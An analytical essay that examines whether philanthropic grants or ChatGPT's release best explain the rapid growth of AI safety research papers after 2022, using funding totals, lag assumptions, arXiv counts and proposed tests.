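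Papers and same-year grants can correlate perfectly even if the papers led to the grants. Suppose a field grows 40% a year for reasons unrelated to grants, and a funder gives $10,000 for every paper published the year before. If the field publishes 100, 140 and 196 papers in three successive years, the funder gives $1 million in the second year and $1.4 million in the third. In both of those years, the field publishes 140 papers per $1 million of that year's grants. A regression would fit perfectly, although the grants produced none of the papers.

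Something similar may happen in AI safety, because funders can only support people who apply. *help us find founders for new ai safety projects*, an appeal on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that Coefficient Giving and other funders get no promising applications for most of the work they want to see. If ChatGPT's release persuaded more good researchers to apply, grants and papers would have risen together as a result, even if many of those researchers would have published without a grant.

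A topic can also grow very quickly without extra money. *Scientific Prizes and the Extraordinary Growth of Scientific Topics* (2020) compared topics whose researchers had won a prize with similar topics without a prizewinner. The prizewinning topics began to grow unusually fast in the first year after the prize. For the topics with available data, NIH funding was the same before and after the prize, and no higher than for the comparison topics, so attention seems to have been enough to produce the growth. ChatGPT brought far more attention to AI than any scientific prize, but researchers also learn from a prize that their colleagues value the topic, which they don't necessarily learn from a popular product.

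Researchers who anticipate a grant may start early and publish before the decision. A regression whose weights begin at year 0 cannot link these papers to that grant. It may attribute them to older grants instead, which would make the lag look longer than it is.

A common check is the Granger test, which measures whether past values of one series improve predictions of another beyond what the second series' own past provides. *The Influence of Biomedical Research on Future Business Funding* (2024) uses it to test whether the number of papers on a topic predicts later government grants to small businesses. Hall and colleagues used a simple version on their sample of manufacturers. Past patents did not help predict a firm's later research spending, so there was little sign that success at patenting led firms to increase their research budgets. But patents and spending in the same year were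 correlated, and the test can't determine which came first within a year.

A Granger test can also be misleading when both series respond to the same event at different speeds. If researchers reacted to ChatGPT within six months and funders took eighteen, papers would predict grants even if no funder looked at the number of papers. Like the regression, the test needs many more observations than AI safety has.

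Records of individual researchers are a better way to check the direction. In *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied people who won NSF education grants between 1990 and 2020, comparing those who already had their first grant with those who would win one later. Publications rose after the award in all four programmes they studied. The two groups' output had followed similar trends before the award, and the apparent effect disappeared when Gao and colleagues pretended that the grants had started earlier than they did.

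Someone could do the same for AI safety by comparing researchers funded in 2021 with researchers first funded in 2023 or 2024. If the earlier group's safety papers rose in 2022 and the later group's did not, that would be good evidence that the grants mattered. The comparison would be much harder from 2023 on, because ChatGPT could have affected both groups. Gao and colleagues also left out everyone who had won two or more NSF grants. Many AI safety researchers live on a series of short grants, so the same rule might exclude most of the people worth studying.

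## Does the output of 2023 reflect decisions of 2021 and 2022?

Most of the grant-funded papers published in 2023 probably came from money committed in 2021 and 2022. The claim that those commitments caused the jump in the field's output in 2023 is much harder to defend, because grants didn't grow nearly enough to double the number of papers.

The main rival explanation is that researchers switched to AI safety from other topics after ChatGPT's release. The general growth of AI research, company safety teams and government money may also have contributed, so the question is how much of the rise in 2023 output each explanation can account for.

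### Papers, staff and grants

The arXiv figures below come from a July 2026 search for phrases specific to AI safety, which counted each paper once. The conference figures are Silva's. Only the combined total for 2021 and 2022 (126) is known, so the table gives the yearly average.

| Year | arXiv papers | Growth | Papers at ten conferences | Open Philanthropy, AI safety ($ million) | Survival and Flourishing Fund, all causes ($ million) |
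|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 351 | – | 63 | 82 | 19 |
| 2022 | 427 | 22% | 63 | 73 | 18 |
| 2023 | 890 | 108% | 160 | 46 | 42 |
| 2024 | 2,191 | 146% | 580 | 28 to 168 | 24 |
| 2025 | 3,813 | 74% | 1,282 | 351 | 35 |

A phrase search misses safety research that uses other words, and wider definitions give far larger numbers. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* puts the total at about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, an average of 7,500 a year, with growth of 312% over the period. Those articles were only about 2% of AI research.

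The grant columns are less reliable. Open Philanthropy's peak of $82 million in 2021 includes all five years of its grant to CHAI. Its 2024 spending has three figures: about $28 million for technical safety in its grants database, about $50 million by its own description, and the $168 million it later said it had committed to AI safety, presumably on a wider definition. The apparent fall after 2021 may therefore be partly due to how grants were counted. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's totals include other causes, and only about $7 million of its $18 million in 2022 went to AI safety.

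The number of people working at AI safety organisations rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff only doubled, from about 300 to 600, while arXiv papers rose ninefold, so the number of papers per technical employee rose from 1.4 to 6.4. Either technical employees became several times more productive, or most of the new papers came from people outside the organisations on the list.

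The second explanation is more likely. Li and colleagues found that in computer science as a whole, most of the growth in papers between 2022 and 2025 came from an increase in the number of authors, while output per author rose only modestly. The staff estimates also leave out many university researchers and Chinese groups. The estimate for CHAI is 10 technical staff, for example, but a member of the centre would have said about 18.

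### What the lag profiles assign to 2021 and 2022

The fast lag profile describes grants to existing staff, the middle one a typical mixture of projects, and the slow one new PhD places. Under each profile, the share of 2023's output that comes from decisions made in 2021 and 2022 also depends on how funding changed over time. The table shows results for constant funding, growth of 50% a year, and Open Philanthropy's totals. Totals for 2018 to 2020 are hard to establish, so the last column assumes $40 million a year from 2017 to 2020. Open Philanthropy gave about $43 million in 2017, and funders in effective altruism together spent roughly $40 million in 2019.

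| Profile | Constant funding | 50% annual growth | Open Philanthropy's totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 55% | 45% | 67% |
| Middle | 60% | 65% | 74% |
| Slow | 10% | 22% | 19% |
| Mixture (50% fast, 30% middle, 20% slow) | 48% | 48% | 62% |

If the middle profile is applied to Open Philanthropy's totals, the output of 2023 was funded by 10% of the $46 million from 2023, 30% of the $73 million from 2022, 30% of the $82 million from 2021, and smaller shares of the totals from 2020 and 2019. These shares add up to $63.1 million, of which $46.5 million comes from 2021 and 2022.

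If funding is constant, the spending pattern that *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* assumed for the 2015 grants gives a similar answer of 68%.

So the first reading of the claim holds, since funders did not spend mainly on new PhD places. Even Open Philanthropy's PhD fellowships went mostly to students already enrolled. But the percentages cover only grant-funded papers and don't show how many papers were grant-funded.

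### Did grants grow enough to double the output?

If the decisions of 2021 and 2022 caused the jump, applying the profiles to the grant totals should reproduce it. The next table shows the result under the same assumptions, plus Open Philanthropy's totals of $1.2 million for 2015 and $6.6 million for 2016, and $50 million for 2024.

| Growth on previous year | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
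| Fast profile | +23% | −12% | −14% |
| Middle profile | +26% | +13% | −3% |
| Slow profile | +40% | +33% | +17% |
| Actual arXiv papers | +22% | +108% | +146% |

The fast and middle profiles come close to the actual growth in 2022, while every profile falls far short of it in 2023. The inputs are so rough that the close match in 2022 may well be luck, but the gap in 2023 is too large for rough inputs to explain.

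More generous assumptions don't close the gap. Adding all of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants, for any cause, and $32 million from the FTX Future Fund raises growth in 2023 under the middle profile from 13% to 31%. Assuming instead that Open Philanthropy gave nothing before 2021 raises it to 60%. If Open Philanthropy's grants in 2023 had stayed at the 2022 level, growth would be 18% under the middle profile and 4% under the fast one.

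Some of the remaining growth came from the general expansion of AI research. Papers at Silva's ten conferences rose 24%, from 8,633 in 2022 to 10,736 in 2023. Suppose that half of the 427 safety papers of 2022 depended on grants and the other half grew at this general rate. General growth would then add about 50 papers in 2023, and grants would add about 30 on the middle profile, or 130 if there was no earlier funding. The actual increase was 463, which leaves between 280 and 380 papers unexplained.

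A weakness of this calculation is that it assumes a dollar buys the same number of papers every year. It may understate the effect of funding, because grants also pay for workshops, mentors and benchmarks that let other researchers publish on safety without a grant, and because newcomers in 2023 could build on earlier papers.

There is also good evidence that the field was expanding before ChatGPT. Of the 69 technical safety groups on a 2025 list, 23 started in 2021 or 2022, compared with three in the previous two years. The 23 include Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and the organisation that became FAR.AI. Applications to the Long-Term Future Fund nearly doubled, from an average of 35 a month in the second half of 2021 to 69 a month in 2022, a year in which ChatGPT was available for only one month.

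But several of the 23 groups, such as Anthropic, are companies that raised money from investors. New organisations also take a long time to produce anything, so those that started in 2022 should have contributed more to the output of 2024 than to that of 2023. And if grants worked mainly by making safety attractive to researchers with other funding, many of the new papers came from researchers who switched to safety after all, and it is very hard to tell whether the grants or ChatGPT persuaded them.

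The conference papers of 2023 are perhaps the best evidence for the funding account. There were 160, two and a half times the average of the previous two years. Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose from 48 in 2022 to 101 in 2023. ICLR 2023 closed its submissions before ChatGPT came out, and ICML 2023 closed eight weeks after. Researchers had done most of the work on those papers before ChatGPT's release. NeurIPS 2023, which accepted almost half of all papers at the three conferences, had a deadline in May, which left more than five months for a quick project. ChatGPT could explain the increase in safety papers if nearly all of it came from NeurIPS, but if ICLR and ICML grew as fast, much of the increase came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it.

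### The growth of 2024 and 2025

The number of papers more than quadrupled between 2023 and 2025. Under the middle profile, the decisions of 2021 and 2022 produced half as much output in 2025 as in 2023. Under the slow profile, their output would also have quadrupled, but that profile describes PhD places, which were a small part of the spending. Most of the later growth therefore had other causes, which may already have been affecting output in 2023.

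Newer grants explain growth in 2025 better than growth in 2024. With Coefficient Giving's own totals of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, the middle profile gives 67% growth in 2025, close to the actual 74%. For 2024, the middle profile gives only 16% and the fast profile 63%, while actual growth was 146%. These estimates are too high if part of the increase from $46 million in 2023 to $168 million in 2024 comes from a change of definition.

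Government money came too late to affect the number of papers in 2023 and was probably too small to have much effect in 2024. The first projects in the National Science Foundation's safety programme started in October 2023. If each of the UK institute's roughly 30 technical researchers had written three papers in 2024, they would have added 90 papers to a field that grew by 1,301. Canada, Australia and the European Union have since funded institutes or programmes, but the published amounts are mostly multi-year budgets, and little of that money could have led to papers by 2024.

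Company research doesn't fill the gap either. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 on generative AI, from a group of institutions that includes the five dominant AI companies. It also reports that companies increasingly keep their findings internal. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's wider count, the ten most prolific companies account for at most 1,787 articles from 2019 to 2024, about 3% of the total.

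Google DeepMind appears on 107 of about 2,300 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS since 2019, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies appear on at most 10% of these papers. Companies may have affected the number of papers more by releasing models that others could study than by publishing their own.

### Which routes were fast enough for ChatGPT

ChatGPT came out thirteen months before the end of 2023. The table applies the delays for each route to its release date.

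| Route | What has to happen first | First preprints |
|---|---|---|
| An author describes current work as safety | A new title and abstract | Early 2023 |
| An established researcher changes topic | One project | Spring to autumn 2023 |
| A company moves its own staff to safety | One project | Spring to autumn 2023 |
| A funder supports a team already in place | 2 to 9 months to payment, then 6 to 12 months of research | Late July 2023 to August 2024 |
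| A newcomer joins a short fellowship | Selection in spring 2023, research in summer | Late 2023 and 2024 |
| A nonprofit hires with a new grant | Payment, hiring, then a project | Mid-2024 onwards |
| A government sets up an institute | Finding leaders and staff | 2024 onwards |
| A student starts a new PhD | Admission for autumn 2023 at the earliest | Autumn 2024 onwards |

Only the first three routes could have produced many preprints in 2023, and all three involve people who already had jobs. If ChatGPT caused most of the jump, it must have done so mainly by redirecting these people. If they changed topic within months, the effect should have been largest in 2023, yet growth was faster in 2024. The slower routes could help explain this, because they would have added papers starting in 2024 and spread ChatGPT's effect over several years.

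Later model releases also contributed to the growth. GPT-4 and the first version of Meta's LLaMA, whose weights researchers could study directly, came out in early 2023. An explanation that credits ChatGPT probably has to include these models and the ones that followed.

Researchers in other subjects responded quickly. *Large Language Models for Cyber Security* (2024), a literature review, found 11 relevant papers from 2022 and 109 from 2023, though AI safety funders had not spent years building up that field. Safety's doubling looks modest in comparison, although tenfold growth is easier from such a small base and a review's selection of papers is not a full count.

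*Topics, Authors, and Institutions in Large Language Model Research* (Movva, Balachandar and colleagues, 2023) is the best source on who was responding. It covers 16,979 papers on language models posted to arXiv between January 2018 and 7 September 2023. Their share of arXiv's Computers and Society section rose from 0.8% before 2023 to 16% in 2023.

Movva and colleagues also checked whether each paper's first author had previously co-written a paper in natural language processing (NLP), the field language models come from. The share who had not rose from 41% in 2022 to 50% in 2023. Of these new authors in 2023, 57% had published in another field. About 28% of all first authors that year had therefore come from other fields, and about 21% had no earlier paper in the data. Among last authors, who are usually senior, the share without an NLP background rose from 29% to 39%.

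These figures are consistent with redirection, but they cover all language model research. A researcher who had worked on language for years and turned to safety in 2023 counts as experienced in this data, even though that is the kind of switch that matters for AI safety. Experienced authors were also more likely than new ones to write about interpretability, the largest subject in safety. The share of redirected researchers in safety could therefore be higher than 28%.

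Growth by subject supports the same conclusion. ChatGPT's makers trained it partly with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. Safety researchers had helped to develop the method years before. An arXiv search for RLHF and related methods returns 43 papers for 2022 and 275 for 2023, more than six times as many. For interpretability, which is less closely tied to ChatGPT, a search for specialist terms returns 81 and 125, an increase of about half.

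It isn't clear how many of the RLHF papers are in the count of 890, because the searches use different phrases. Many of the RLHF papers are also about making commercial models more useful. Calling them safety research makes the ChatGPT explanation look stronger and the growth of safety research look larger.

The philanthropic funders gave mainly to American and British organisations, so their grants also don't easily explain why output grew faster in China and India. In the Emerging Technology Observatory's wider count, annual output between 2019 and 2024 grew by 66% in the United States, 119% in the United Kingdom, 365% in China and 1,481% in India. But this count includes a lot of research on the reliability of ordinary AI systems, so the growth in China and India may have little to do with safety in the narrow sense.

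### The start and stop of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and collapsed that November, so its effect on AI safety funding is unusually easy to date. It supported AI safety and biosecurity, among other causes (Fortune, 2022). The team resigned on 11 November, the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

The amounts are much less clear than the dates. At its launch the fund planned to give at least $100 million and possibly $1 billion in its first year, and by 1 September it said it had awarded $160 million across all causes, according to a second article in Fortune (2022). Financial Advisor cites an unnamed person familiar with the matter who said about $90 million of the promised grants would never be paid. If the $160 million included every promise, the fund paid about $70 million, or 44%. If the fund promised more in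 September and October, it may have paid more.

AI safety received between $19 million and $32 million of the awards up to August, depending on which grants count. Applying the same 44% to the $32 million gives about $14 million paid. The $160 million includes pandemic research and everything else the fund supported, so comparing it with the $19 million doesn't show that the fund paid very little of what it promised.

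Some grantees also couldn't rely on money they had already received. The American Bankruptcy Institute's summary of a Reuters report describes researchers who were trying to repay grants before anyone could order them to. Payments made in the three months before the bankruptcy were the most exposed to being reclaimed. A group in that position might stop hiring in December 2022 even though it had received its full grant.

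At the invented rate of one paper per $100,000, the fund's $32 million would pay for 320 papers. The middle profile puts 32 of them in 2022, 96 in 2023 and 96 in 2024. The 96 papers in 2023 would be a fifth of that year's increase. If the fund paid only $14 million, the 2023 figure would fall to 42. If it paid the full $32 million but each paper cost $500,000, the figure would be 19. Some of the fund's larger safety grants went to organisations that already had staff, such as $6.6 million to Redwood Research in July 2022, so part of the output may have come sooner than in this profile.

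The fund's collapse should have reduced the number of papers somewhat later. If the fund would otherwise have given AI safety another $32 million in each of 2023 and 2024, then at $100,000 per paper and with the middle profile, the field would have lost 32 papers in 2023 and 128 in 2024. The 2024 loss would be about 6% of the 2,191 papers published that year, too little to see in the yearly total when the field was growing fastest. Paper counts around the fund's start or collapse therefore cannot confirm or refute the funding account.

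The Long-Term Future Fund also had to respond. At the end of 2022 it raised its standard to a level that would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. In mid-2023 it put on hold about 40% of the grants that met the new standard. This mostly affected individuals and small projects, and the papers they didn't write would have come out in late 2023 and 2024.

Comparing the fund's own grantees would be much more informative, but nobody seems to have done it. The fund chose all of them, paid some before November 2022 and left others with nothing. ChatGPT affected both groups at the same time. If the paid researchers published clearly more on safety in 2023 and 2024 than the unpaid ones, the money mattered. The comparison would be imperfect because the fund may have paid its most urgent or best-prepared grantees first, and some unpaid grantees will have found another funder.

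### Records that could separate the accounts

The easiest first test is to count papers by month, since arXiv records the day of every submission. Safety papers averaged about 36 a month in 2022. If earlier grants caused the growth in 2023, we would expect a fairly steady climb, for example from 45 papers in January to 103 in December, which matches the actual total for the year. If researchers were responding to ChatGPT, the count might stay at 36 a month through March and then jump to about 87.

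The first pattern has about 151 papers in the first three months and the second has 108. Random variation in a count of 108 is about 10 papers either way (the square root of the count), so a gap of 43 would be easy to detect. Conference deadlines make some months busier than others, so each month should be compared with the same month in earlier years. A sudden jump in spring would be strong evidence against grants as the main cause. A steady climb would be weaker evidence for grants, because researchers may have reacted to ChatGPT gradually.

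Funding acknowledgements are more direct evidence. A search through the full text of about 2,300 safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS from 2019 to mid-2026 found a link to a known safety organisation or funder in about 600. Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10 and the Future of Life Institute in 8. Linked papers rose from five of nine in 2019 to 150 of 954 in 2026, while the number of unlinked papers grew much faster.

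Excluding 2026, about a third of the papers have a link. The share was probably higher in 2023, since it was falling over time and most of the papers are from 2024 and 2025. If it was between a third and a half, and every linked paper depended on a grant, the middle profile's 74% would mean that decisions made in 2021 and 2022 account for between 25% and 37% of the safety papers of 2023.

That range could be too high, because the links include companies such as Google DeepMind that needed no grant. It could also be too low, because the list of organisations was incomplete, the search missed around 10% of affiliations, and authors don't always name their funders. Independent researchers also do much of their writing outside conference papers. The underlying data cover individual papers, so anyone could calculate the share for 2023 alone.

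The third record is the authors' publication history. For each safety paper of 2023, someone could look up what its authors had published by the end of 2022 and sort them into those who had already worked on safety, those who had published only on other subjects, and those who had published nothing. Movva and colleagues did the equivalent for language models, but there seems to be no such analysis for AI safety.

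Checking the last author as well as the first would be important. A new PhD student looks like a beginner entering the field even when the paper exists because their professor has just switched to safety. Beginners who came through MATS or a job at a safety nonprofit are better evidence of people entering the field, and records from MATS and the nonprofits would identify most of them.

If most senior authors in 2023 had previously published only on other subjects and named no safety funder, the best explanation would be that they moved into safety without grants. If many did name one, a grant awarded in 2021 or early 2022 would mean that a funder had persuaded them to switch before ChatGPT was released. A grant from the second half of 2023 would be very weak evidence of this, because the researcher may have switched already and sought money afterwards.
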